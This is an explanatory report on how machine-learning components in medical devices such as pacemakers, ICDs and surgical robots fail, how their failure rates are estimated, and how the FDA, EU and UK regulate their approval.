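# Machine learning in medical devices: regulatory approval and the failure evidence for pacemakers and surgical robots

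## Learned components in medical devices and what counts as a failure

Some medical devices contain software that nobody wrote out as rules. Engineers collect examples, such as heart recordings that cardiologists have labelled, and fit a model to them. The model then labels new recordings, marks anatomy on a surgeon's screen or adjusts a dose. A part of a device whose behaviour comes from data in this way is a *learned component*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices for sale in the United States, calls a device with such a component an *AI-enabled device*. (Since autumn 2026 some FDA pages may write "SI", for Super Intelligence, in place of "AI", so a search should try both.)

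Average accuracy is not enough to show that a device acting on the body through a model learned from data fails rarely enough. A model that gets 99 recordings in 100 right may be a useful second reader of X-rays, but a heart beats roughly 100,000 times a day, and the same accuracy applied to every beat would mean about 1,000 errors daily. No device is perfectly safe. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) defines risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and treats a system as safe when its risk is below what society tolerates in that setting.

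### What the devices do

A pacemaker treats a heart that beats too slowly. Yale Medicine's *Cardiac Pacemaker* describes two parts: a pulse generator, which holds the battery and usually sits in the left side of the chest, and one to three leads, the wires that run through a blood vessel to the heart. When the device senses too slow a rhythm, it sends an electrical pulse down the lead to prompt a beat. The basic decision, to pace if no beat occurs within a set interval, is a simple rule that requires no learned component.

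An implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD) tracks the heartbeat through thin wires and delivers a shock when it detects a dangerously fast or chaotic rhythm in the heart's main pumping chambers. Most ICDs with wires through the veins also work as pacemakers, according to the American Heart Association's *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator (ICD)*. A pacemaker can give only low-energy pulses, according to *What Is an Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator?* from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), so it cannot work as an ICD. An implanted heart monitor gives no treatment. It sits under the skin, records the heart's electrical activity for months or years, and sends suspicious parts of the recording to a clinic.

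Most surgical robots have little independence. With the da Vinci system, a surgeon at a console controls every movement of the instruments. Researchers grade surgical robots from Level 1, where the surgeon keeps complete control, to Level 5, where the robot operates without human involvement. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, puts 86% of FDA-cleared surgical robots at Level 1 and 6% at Level 3, where a robot carries out a task by itself while the surgeon supervises. *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI* describes Level 1 robots that can filter out hand tremor or keep instruments out of "no-fly zones", and Level 2 robots that can drill bone once the surgeon has supplied all the settings. Machine learning in surgery is therefore used more to interpret the operation than to perform it. The National Academies list its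 main uses as identifying organs, tracking instruments, recognising which phase an operation has reached and predicting how long it will take, along with work on single skills such as suturing.

### Three roles for a learned component

A learned component can inform a clinician who decides later, guide a clinician during a procedure, or act by itself. Human factors researchers split automation into four stages, which *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* lists as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. An informing component stops after the analysis. A guiding component delivers its analysis during the procedure, sometimes with a suggested decision, and an acting component performs all four stages. The role matters more here than the model's sophistication because it determines who can catch an error and how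 long they have to do so.

The first case is a learned component that informs the cardiologist. It sits in an implanted monitor and discards recordings that look like false alarms. One night the patient's heart pauses for several seconds, and the model classes the recording as noise and discards it. The cardiologist who reviews that week's transmissions finds nothing unusual and plans no treatment, and a month later the patient faints on the stairs. In the weeks between, the fainting could have been prevented if, for example, the patient had mentioned dizziness or a recording of a second pause had got through. The opposite error, passing on a harmless recording, takes up a minute or so of the cardiologist's time.

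Missed cases are the harder errors to catch, because the system gives the clinician nothing to check. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system that failed to identify 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Nurses and doctors could still recognise the missed cases unaided, and software meant to inform clinicians relies on that safeguard. Frequent alerts that are mostly false probably weaken it.

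In the guiding role the time shrinks to minutes or seconds. Suppose a learned component labels the ducts on the screen during a gallbladder removal, and labels the common bile duct, which must stay intact, as the small duct that the surgeon means to cut. The surgeon cuts it, and the patient needs repair surgery. The surgeon's own reading of the anatomy could stop the error, and so could an assistant or an X-ray of the ducts before the cut. A no-fly zone might stop it too, but only if the boundary comes from some other source than the model that mislabelled the duct. All of these depend on a surgeon who keeps checking, and someone who has watched the labels come out right 200 times may look less hard at the next one. (The injury reports about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, concern this role.)

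An ICD that used a learned component to classify rhythms would act by itself. If the model mistook ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps no blood, for electrical noise, the device would withhold its shock. The patient would lose consciousness within seconds and die within minutes unless a bystander fetched an external defibrillator. The opposite error is a painful shock for a harmless rhythm, which conventional ICDs already sometimes deliver. The Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy Association, a patient organisation, tells patients that a doctor can usually deal with these inappropriate shocks by changing the device's programming. Reprogramming after the event would be too late for a missed fibrillation, so the device must already have a *fallback*, a simpler mechanism (elsewhere it may be a person) that takes over when the learned component fails or is unsure. For example,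 a plain rule could order a shock whenever the heart rate stays above a limit, regardless of the model's output, but it would also bring back some of the unnecessary shocks that the model was meant to avoid.

Some devices that act alone still leave time to correct an error. Closed-loop insulin systems, in which an algorithm reads a glucose sensor and controls a pump, can overdose a patient, but the patient may have time to notice and eat sugar. Other devices fit more than one role. IDx-DR, which *Developing medical devices with emerging technologies* describes as the first FDA-authorized system to make a diagnosis without a physician's interpretation, looks for diabetic eye disease in images of the retina. It does not physically act on the patient, but if it misses the disease, the patient goes home without a clinician having looked at the images, and the disease may go undetected until the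 next screening visit.

### Counting failures

A *dangerous failure* is a wrong or missing output that can injure the patient if nothing else intervenes. This definition separates the component's failures from the ability of people and other mechanisms to catch them. If a guidance model fails dangerously in 1 procedure in 1,000 and surgeons catch nine in ten of those failures, 1 procedure in 10,000 ends in injury. If surgeons come to trust the display and catch only half, the figure rises to 1 in 2,000, even though the model hasn't changed. An assessor who looks only at injuries would miss how much of the safety came from the surgeons.

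The *per-use failure rate* is the probability of a dangerous failure in one use, so it requires a definition of "one use". A model that labels 30 video frames a second labels 216,000 frames in a two-hour operation. One mislabelled frame will rarely hurt anyone, but a wrong label that persists while the surgeon cuts may, so the procedure is usually a more sensible unit than the frame.

Exposure to implants is usually measured in *patient-years*, where one patient-year is one patient using a device for one year. A thousand patients followed for two years make 2,000 patient-years. At a rate of one dangerous failure per million decisions, a device that decides once a day fails about once in 2,700 patient-years, while one that decides every minute fails about once in two patient-years.

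A device's failure rate has to be estimated from the number of failures in a trial, and a count of zero does not show that the rate is zero. The *upper confidence bound* is the highest failure rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence, such as 95%. After 300 independent uses without a failure, the 95% bound is still about 1 in 100. This bound is the relevant figure for a safety claim because it shows how high the failure rate could be without the trial having revealed it.

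Each of these figures also depends on the device's *operational profile*, the mix of patients, conditions and inputs in real use. Testing on a different mix gives a different rate, and the difference can be large for learned components.

### Failing with every part intact

Engineers treat hardware failures, such as fractured leads, depleted batteries and seized motors, as random. They cannot predict which lead will fracture, but they can estimate how many in a thousand will fracture in a year, and they can often add a second part as a backup. A learned component instead fails systematically. Once its makers have frozen the model, the same input normally produces the same output, so every copy of the device will keep misreading the same kinds of input, even when no part is broken. Adding a second copy of the model does not help because it makes the same errors.

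Ordinary software also has systematic faults, but an engineer can read a written rule and work out what it does with an odd input. A trained model comes with no such statement of its limits, which depend on the training examples in ways its makers may not know. Safety standards already distinguish faults from limits. The National Academies contrast functional safety, which analyses faults and malfunctions, with ISO 21448, a newer road-vehicle standard for systems that work as intended but meet a situation beyond their capabilities. Their report also describes a drone-racing controller, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human pilots easily outflew it.

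Conditions in hospitals change all the time. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) describe population shifts, as when the patients in a region age, and acquisition shifts, as when a hospital replaces a scanner or updates its software. Either can give the model inputs that it handles badly.

It may seem odd to speak of a failure *rate* for something that gives the same answer every time. The chance comes from the inputs. If inputs of kind $i$ make up a share $w_i$ of real use and the model fails on a fraction $p_i$ of them, the overall rate is

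$$p = \sum_i w_i\, p_i .$$

A rhythm classifier might fail on 1 in 10,000 ordinary recordings and on 1 in 20 recordings of an unusual rhythm. If the unusual rhythm makes up 0.1% of the test set, the measured failure rate is about 1.5 in 10,000. In a clinic where that rhythm makes up 5% of recordings, the same device would fail on about 26 in 10,000, about 17 times the test-set rate.

The failures also cluster, because a patient whose heart regularly produces the unusual rhythm may have repeated failures while most patients have none. An average of one failure per 100 patient-years could mean a small risk spread evenly over all patients, or one patient in every hundred whose device fails once a year for as long as it is implanted.

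Reports from devices on the market loosely fit this picture. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched US and European safety reports for 903 AI-enabled devices. They found software problems for 38 devices, usage problems for 31, output problems for 26, mechanical problems for 18 and electrical problems for 11. The low hardware counts are expected because most of the 903 devices are pure software. The usage problems deserve more attention because the definition of dangerous failure above excludes a clinician's misuse of a correct output, so an assessor has to count such misuse separately.

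### The devices authorized so far

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted 1,357 devices on it as of 5 December 2025. The Congressional Research Service, in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), put the total at about 1,450 by June 2026 and noted that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any generative AI device. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, found 1,614 entries on the version the FDA last updated on 4 September 2026. The FDA also adds older devices once their decision summaries appear, so the total for a past year can still grow.

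A device can have several entries because a new version can get its own. When Alshahrani merged the versions, 1,614 entries became 1,195 devices. Radiology accounts for 76.2% of the entries, cardiovascular devices for 9.5% and neurology for 4.5%. About 96% came through 510(k) clearance, which requires substantial equivalence to a device already legally on the market.

Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, sorted the 1,357 entries of January 2026 by main function:

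| Main function | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting images and signals | 780 | 57.5% |
| Decision support and prediction | 380 | 28.0% |
| Treatment planning and therapeutic support | 104 | 7.7% |
| Measurement and modelling | 78 | 5.7% |
| Workflow and information management | 15 | 1.1% |

These categories only roughly match the three roles. Most entries seem to be informing devices. Software that spots polyps during a colonoscopy guides a clinician in real time, but it would count as image interpretation under Rowe and colleagues' definitions. The 104 treatment entries include surgical navigation and robotics, but also radiotherapy planning systems, which are used before treatment starts. Devices that act by themselves must be a small fraction of the total, though none of these studies counted them.

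Implants are rarer still. Among the 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024, Windecker and colleagues found 664 that were software only and just 6 implants. This may be an undercount, because the FDA finds devices mainly by searching public summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms, and the search could miss an implant whose paperwork never mentions machine learning.

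## Which approval route applies and what it demands

Most AI-enabled devices reached the US market through 510(k) clearance, but a pacemaker cannot use that route. The route depends on what a device does to the patient and what is already for sale, and hardly at all on whether the software learned from data.

An assessor should first settle whether the software is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act excluded several kinds of software from the FDA's authority, including administrative tools, wellness apps, patient records and some decision support for clinicians, according to the Congressional Research Service. Decision support is excluded only if the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that analyses medical images or heart signals is not exempt, so a rhythm classifier or a model that labels bile ducts is still a device. In January 2026 the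 FDA widened the exemptions to cover more wellness features and decision support tools, according to MedTech Dive (2026).

Devices fall into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) or Class III (high risk). Makers of devices in any class must register them, report adverse events and run a quality system. Pacemakers and ICDs are in Class III because they sustain life. Implanted heart monitors and the da Vinci robots are in Class II.

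| Route | Legal test | Typical evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Same intended use as a device already on the market, and at least as safe and effective | Comparison with the earlier device, bench and software tests, often accuracy on stored cases | FDA review staff, sometimes after an accredited outside reviewer |
| De Novo classification | No earlier equivalent, and general or special controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Performance tests, often with a clinical study | FDA review staff, whose order creates a new device type |
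| Premarket approval (PMA) | Valid scientific evidence gives reasonable assurance that this device is safe and effective | Clinical trials, bench tests, inspection of the factory | The FDA, sometimes after an advisory panel's non-binding vote |
| PMA supplement | The PMA test, applied to a change in an approved device | Bench tests, plus clinical data for larger changes | FDA review staff |

None of these tests sets a maximum failure rate. The FDA's reviewers decide what rate is acceptable for each device, so "reasonable assurance" can mean a very low rate for one device and a modest rate for another.

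### How a 510(k) chain admits a learned component

A maker seeking 510(k) clearance names a *predicate*, an earlier device to compare the new one with. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the maker must also show that the difference raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Replacing a written rule with a learned component is a difference in technology, but it doesn't necessarily disqualify the device.

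Suppose that in 1998 a company sells a portable heart monitor that flags a rhythm as irregular if the gaps between beats vary too much. In 2012 a competitor adds better noise filters and gets clearance by comparing its monitor with the first. In 2021 a third company replaces the rule with a neural network. The intended use is still to flag irregular rhythms for a cardiologist, and the reviewer still asks how many irregular rhythms the monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises. The company runs the old and new software on the same stored recordings, shows that the network does at least as well, and gets clearance. In 2024 a fourth company with another network can cite the third company's monitor as its comparison.

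Nobody in this case was required to ask how a network behaves on inputs unlike its training data. A reviewer could have treated that as a different question of safety, which would have closed the 510(k) route, or as the old question of accuracy, and asked for a more varied test set. FDA staff do ask for more data, so clearance is not automatic. But they still judge the device against its predecessor's performance, and nobody chose that level of performance by working out what a patient can tolerate.

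Small losses in accuracy can also accumulate from one device to the next. Reviewers might accept a device that misses up to one percentage point more cases than its predicate. If the first device in a chain misses 2% of cases, the fifth could then miss 6%, even though every comparison met the limit. This is a worst case, since a reviewer may look further back than the immediate predicate.

Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the predicates of AI-enabled devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third descended from devices without AI. In radiology, the software's task often changed along the chain of predicates. The FDA is developing guidance on some of these issues. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes documents on choosing a predicate, on clinical data in 510(k) submissions and on the evidence for implants that use the 510(k)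 route, as well as one on surgical robots.

### De Novo, premarket approval and supplements

If a new kind of device has no usable predicate and its risk is low or moderate, its maker can request De Novo classification. The FDA then examines the device itself and writes *special controls*, requirements that apply to it and every later device of the type. IDx-DR, the diabetic eye disease system, came through this route in 2018, and a competing system, EyeArt, obtained 510(k) clearance in 2020 by comparison with it. Later makers may therefore never have to supply what the FDA leaves out of the special controls.

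Premarket approval is the most demanding of the American routes. The maker must show that its device is reasonably safe and effective, usually with clinical trials, rather than compare it with a predicate. Even so, a learned component in a pacemaker may not face a trial of its own, because makers usually change an approved device and file a supplement. The FDA may then ask only for the information needed to support the change.

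The type of supplement depends on how large the change is. A panel-track supplement covers a major change, such as a new use, and needs substantial clinical data. A 180-day supplement covers a significant change in design, software or labelling, and often needs only bench tests and limited clinical data. A real-time supplement covers a minor change that the maker and the FDA can settle in a meeting. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014) counted 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements for pacemakers, ICDs and related implants between 1979 and 2012. Many of those supplements dealt with manufacturing or other small matters, but the ratio shows that a current model can be many changes removed from the one supported by the original trial.

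So the supplement type is worth finding out early. If a maker replaced a pacemaker's sensing rule with a learned classifier, a panel-track supplement would probably include new patient data, while a 180-day supplement for the same classifier might not.

### Changing the model after authorization

Manufacturers want to retrain machine-learning components as new data come in. Ordinarily, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness needs a new 510(k) or a PMA supplement. A 2022 law added another option, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA authorizes the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another submission.

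The FDA published its current final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. It replaced a version from December 2024 and covers AI-enabled devices on the 510(k), De Novo and PMA routes. A plan has three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the maker intends. They should be few, testable and within the device's intended use. The maker must also state whether software or people will make each change, and whether it will reach every device or only some sites.
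- The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and test data kept apart from the training data.
- The *impact assessment* compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers what happens when all the changes accumulate.

In a January 2025 webinar on the earlier version, the FDA used the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers in real time and is packaged with an imaging drug. The system's plan allows the maker to speed up detection as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. The maker retrains the model according to the protocol, and image processing becomes 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy. The maker can release this version after documenting the change in its quality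 system. Later, the maker wants to release a version for a different dose of the drug. The plan doesn't cover doses and the change could affect safety, so the maker needs a new submission.

Even for a change listed in the plan, the maker must file a new submission if the retrained model cannot meet the plan's acceptance criteria, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too.

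In the 2024 version of its PCCP guidance, the FDA explains that a competitor who cites a device with a PCCP in a 510(k) submission must compare against the version the FDA originally authorized, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, the competitor could gain clearance by matching a version that no reviewer had examined. In the same document, the FDA encourages makers of implants and life-sustaining devices to discuss a proposed plan with the agency early.

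For a device with a very low tolerable failure rate, the plan's weak point is its acceptance criterion. Suppose an unusual rhythm makes up 0.1% of a test set. A retrained model could fail on every instance of it, yet overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, and slight gains elsewhere would hide the drop. A plan for a device that acts on the patient would need separate criteria for rare, dangerous cases. The old version's record in patients also doesn't automatically apply to the new version, because retraining can introduce new errors.

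### The lifecycle guidance

In January 2025 the FDA published a draft guidance that covers more than PCCPs. According to *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025), the 67-page draft runs from design through testing to monitoring on the market, with recommendations on the user interface, risk, data, bias and what to put in a submission. It also addresses two meanings of "validation" that an assessor could confuse. AI developers often use the word for tuning a model during development, whereas the FDA uses it for confirming that a finished product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. A manufacturer's reported "validation accuracy" may therefore come from data used to tune the model.

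The guidance still appears to be a draft. The FDA put the final version on its "B-list" of documents to publish if resources permit in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. In April 2026, Michelle Tarver, director of the FDA's device centre, said staff were still reviewing the comments, MedTech Dive reported. Even the final version would not be binding, since FDA guidance consists of recommendations. Makers tend to follow it anyway, because the reviewers who wrote it will read their submissions.

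### Generative AI and the pilot

Generative AI fits the existing routes less well because it can produce an open-ended variety of text or images. Testers can count a rhythm classifier's errors because it has only a handful of possible outputs, but they cannot list every answer a chatbot might give patients about insulin. On 18 August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to gather views on the problem. The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and the FDA expressly leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the approaches discussed.

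The FDA would rate each function by how independently it acts and how bad the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. Independence ranges from plain information, through information that directs an action, to supervised and then fully autonomous action. In the FDA's examples, as reported in the consultancy Innolitics's *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advice on adjusting a basal insulin dose ranks high, though both only provide information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A disclaimer telling the patient to talk to a doctor does not make an instruction less directive.

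This is close to the distinction between informing, guiding and acting, and it does not depend on the AI being generative. But the law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA has not explained how the grid relates to Classes I to III, or how much evidence each region would require.

For premarket review the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. The maker would first run the finished device through benchmarks covering clinical knowledge, safety behaviour, performance across groups of patients and, for systems that carry out tasks in several steps, the ability to act safely. Clinical confirmation would follow, in one of five forms:

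1. running the device on past patients' data;
2. *shadow deployment*, where it runs in a live clinic but nobody sees its outputs;
3. conversations with actors playing patients;
4. clinicians' judgments of its answers in real cases;
5. a prospective study.

Shadow deployment is most relevant to devices that act on patients, because it exposes a model to the real mix of patients without letting it affect their care. How many cases this requires is still unresolved. Adrienne Lenz, a regulatory expert at a law firm, writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that benchmarking and confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names, and that the difficulty will be sample sizes and statistics, on which the FDA has asked for advice. Lenz also finds no discussion of how makers should set the design requirements that determine acceptance criteria.

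In the paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists possible forms of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for declining performance. Many makers will build on a model that another company owns and can update, so the FDA also asks how they would detect an update.

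The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing healthcare providers want developers held responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them. It also asks the FDA not to let a device's position on the grid determine its approval route (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Formal policy may take years. The final PCCP guidance came more than five years after the FDA's first discussion paper on changes to AI devices, published in 2019.

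A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that, as of September 2026, the FDA had not authorized a generative device, though that depends somewhat on how "generative device" is defined. Innolitics describes UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as using a language model to conduct the conversation on top of a fixed protocol. The FDA could clear it as a conventional device with a new conversational interface.

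Some generative products are reaching patients without authorization, through a pilot called TEMPO. According to the FDA's page *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a US maker can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements while clinicians use its device in a particular Medicare payment programme. These can include premarket authorization and the rules on informed consent and ethics review. The maker collects data on real use, reports at intervals (the FDA suggests every six months) and must eventually apply for authorization in the normal way. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten makers in each of four areas: early heart, kidney and metabolic disease; established heart, kidney and metabolic disease; chronic muscle and joint pain; and depression or anxiety.

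Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, was the first participant in the digital health pilot, as Reuter (2026) reported in *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*. Cadence followed with an AI-assisted tool for managing high blood pressure, and Limbic with a voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. Critics object that the companies largely define their own safety limits, according to Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026). According to the FDA's own page, applicants do propose their own performance goals and analysis plans, which partly supports the objection, but the agency considers these proposals when it selects participants. Devices that could pose a serious risk to patients are not eligible, which rules out anything resembling a machine-learning pacemaker or an autonomous surgical robot.

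### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a maker hires a *notified body* to assess its device and issue the certificate. National authorities designate these organisations, and no central agency approves devices. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, and Class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Active implants such as pacemakers are Class III, as are devices whose built-in diagnostic function largely determines the treatment, such as closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators.

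European law also lets makers argue from equivalence, but on narrower terms than the 510(k) route. Makers of implants and Class III devices must generally run clinical investigations. To rely on a competitor's data instead, a maker needs a contract giving it full access to the competitor's technical documentation, and competitors seldom have reason to sign one. This makes it much harder to build a long chain of comparisons among rival companies' devices.

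The EU's AI Act adds to the requirements of device law. It classes a learned component as high-risk AI if the device needs a notified body's assessment, and it gives the maker duties concerning data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act sets no numerical failure rate. Similar to the PCCP, it allows changes without a new assessment if the maker determined them in advance and the first assessment covered them. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as 2 August 2028, and a month later it proposed moving most of the requirements for medical devices into device law. The Act's consolidated text gives the date in force.

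The United Kingdom left the EU before the Medical Device Regulation fully applied. Its own rules, from 2002, derive from older EU directives and put much software in the lowest class, where makers certify their own devices. For higher classes, an *approved body* does the job of the notified body, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supervises. Great Britain still accepts devices with the EU's CE mark, so many makers seek only the European certificate. Since 2024 the MHRA has also run the AI Airlock, a programme in which makers and regulators work together on the evidence problems of particular AI devices.

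### How flexible the review should be

Supporters of lighter premarket review point out that a trial tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers and has lobbied for lighter review since 2024, contends that the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before its first sale, while monitoring after launch catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics has an obvious commercial interest, but it is right about the value of monitoring, because only large-scale use supplies enough cases to find very rare failures.

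The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also argues that if a small difference in how a maker describes a device leads to a far heavier burden, makers will design around the boundary and pay less attention to the risk, so requirements should rise gradually. Delay also harms patients, at least where a tool helps and a clinician can catch its mistakes.

The first objection to relaxing premarket demands in exchange for postmarket monitoring is that the monitoring might not happen. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are already looser than they should be and that vendors do not always keep their products working well. 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association sees gaps in monitoring under the existing routes. The FDA's powers are also uncertain, and Congress has ordered the agency to report on what legal changes it would need to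 oversee AI-enabled devices after deployment. If the FDA relaxed its premarket demands before that question was settled, makers could sell their devices sooner, but patients might wait years for the oversight. Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows postmarket data to fill some gaps in evidence about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice.

The argument for flexibility also weakens as a device becomes more independent. If a device has a dangerous failure rate of 1 in 1,000 that premarket tests did not reveal, 20,000 uses in the first year would produce about 20 dangerous failures. Before monitoring has enough cases to show a pattern, around two patients would be harmed if the device informs clinicians who catch nine in ten failures, but all 20 may be harmed if it acts alone and has no fallback. Monitoring might miss some of those failures, because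 when an ICD withholds a shock and the patient dies, the death can appear to have been caused by the heart disease for which the patient received the device.

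## What failure numbers regulators ask for and receive

No FDA rule or guidance sets a maximum failure rate for learned components in general. The manufacturer proposes a target for its own device, argues that it makes clinical sense, and runs a study to show that the device meets it. Some types of device have numerical limits, but these apply whether or not the device uses machine learning. They mostly concern average accuracy or the durability of parts.

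The FDA's draft lifecycle guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is the closest thing to a general rule. It recommends that makers set their criteria for success before the study starts and justify them, for example from the medical literature or earlier studies. It also recommends comparing the target with a confidence limit, because an estimate alone doesn't account for chance variation in the sample. A device with a target of 90% sensitivity would then need the lower end of its 95% confidence interval to exceed 90%, which is harder than achieving a measured sensitivity of 90%. The draft leaves the choice of target to the maker and the reviewers.

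*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include finalizing this draft and a draft guidance on surgical robots that the agency had published a week earlier.

### Where numerical limits exist

The special controls in recent De Novo orders mostly name a performance measure without setting a required value. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) arose from a program that estimates how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Makers of such software must report objective measures, such as sensitivity or the size of the error, on data kept apart from the training data. The test set must also hold enough cases from important groups of patients to give each group its own confidence interval. Reviewers decide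 how good the results must be.

Two orders that the FDA (2026) published on 1 June follow the same pattern. One covers software that highlights anatomical landmarks on live ultrasound images before a regional anaesthetic. The software guides the clinician, who could misplace the needle if a label is wrong. The maker must test how accurately it locates landmarks under realistic clinical conditions, show that users can identify structures correctly after reading only the instructions, and warn against over-reliance. The other order covers monitors that gauge how an anaesthetised patient responds to pain. Their makers must demonstrate "the required accuracy" against a reference method, but the regulation doesn't give a figure.

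Some special controls do contain figures. Integrated continuous glucose monitors are sensors whose readings can drive an automatic insulin pump, and their regulation (21 CFR 862.1355) sets accuracy limits for each range of blood sugar. For readings below 70 mg/dL, for instance, the maker must show with 95% confidence that more than 85% fall within 15 mg/dL of the true value. The regulation also has a separate rule for the most dangerous errors. In the maker's study, no true value may be above 180 when the sensor reads below 70, or below 70 when the sensor reads above 180. This is about as close as the FDA comes to a limit on dangerous failures, but it applies only to the results of one study. A study of 3,000 independent readings without such an error would still be compatible with an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

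Automated external defibrillators are a closer parallel to an ICD with a learned rhythm classifier, since the bystander using one can't check its reading of the heart rhythm. In 1997 an American Heart Association task force led by Richard Kerber recommended that these devices recognise more than 90% of cases of coarse ventricular fibrillation, tested on at least 200 recordings, and withhold the shock in more than 99% of normal rhythms. Makers still report results against these goals. A device could meet them and still miss nearly one in ten cases of coarse ventricular fibrillation. That is defensible for a patient who has already collapsed and would very probably die without a shock, but it would be a poor standard for an implant that someone relies on for ten years.

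A *performance goal* is a fixed target, usually based on the results of earlier devices, that a trial without a control group has to beat. For Micra, a pacemaker without leads that sits inside the heart, the safety goal was that more than 83% of patients go six months without a major complication. Reynolds and colleagues reported in 2016 that 96% did, with a 95% interval of 93.9% to 97.3%, so Micra beat its goal easily. But the goal covers the operation, the hardware and the software together, and each patient counts once. A pacemaker makes about 18 million decisions in six months, one for each heartbeat, so a complication rate per patient gives almost no information about how often those decisions fail.

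The trial of IDx-DR, a machine learning system that detects diabetic eye disease, had a published performance goal of 85% sensitivity. The system detected the disease in 173 of the 198 patients who had it, or 87%, but the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval was about 82%. Because that limit is below 85%, the result would not meet the goal under the stricter comparison in the 2025 draft. An assessor who reads that a device "met its performance goal" should therefore check whether the estimate or the lower limit met it.

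Hardware tests have the most specific pass criteria. Under the European pacemaker standard EN 45502-2-1, the flexible part of a lead has to survive 47,000 bends, and the part next to the connector 82,000, without a conductor breaking. These tests work because metal fatigue builds up with every bend, so a machine can reproduce years of wear in weeks. They don't give a failure rate, though, because a laboratory bends only a sample of leads. No equivalent test exists for a frozen machine learning model, because it would normally give the same answer every time it was given the same recording.

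### Two standards that leave the number open

Makers usually support their safety case with two international standards, ISO 14971 for risk management and IEC 62304 for software, but neither supplies the missing failure rate.

ISO 14971 (third edition, 2019) requires the maker's top management to write a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, taking account of the law, the state of the art and the concerns of patients and others affected. The maker then estimates each risk, reduces it where necessary and judges the remaining risk against its own criteria. The standard explicitly does not set an acceptable level of risk.

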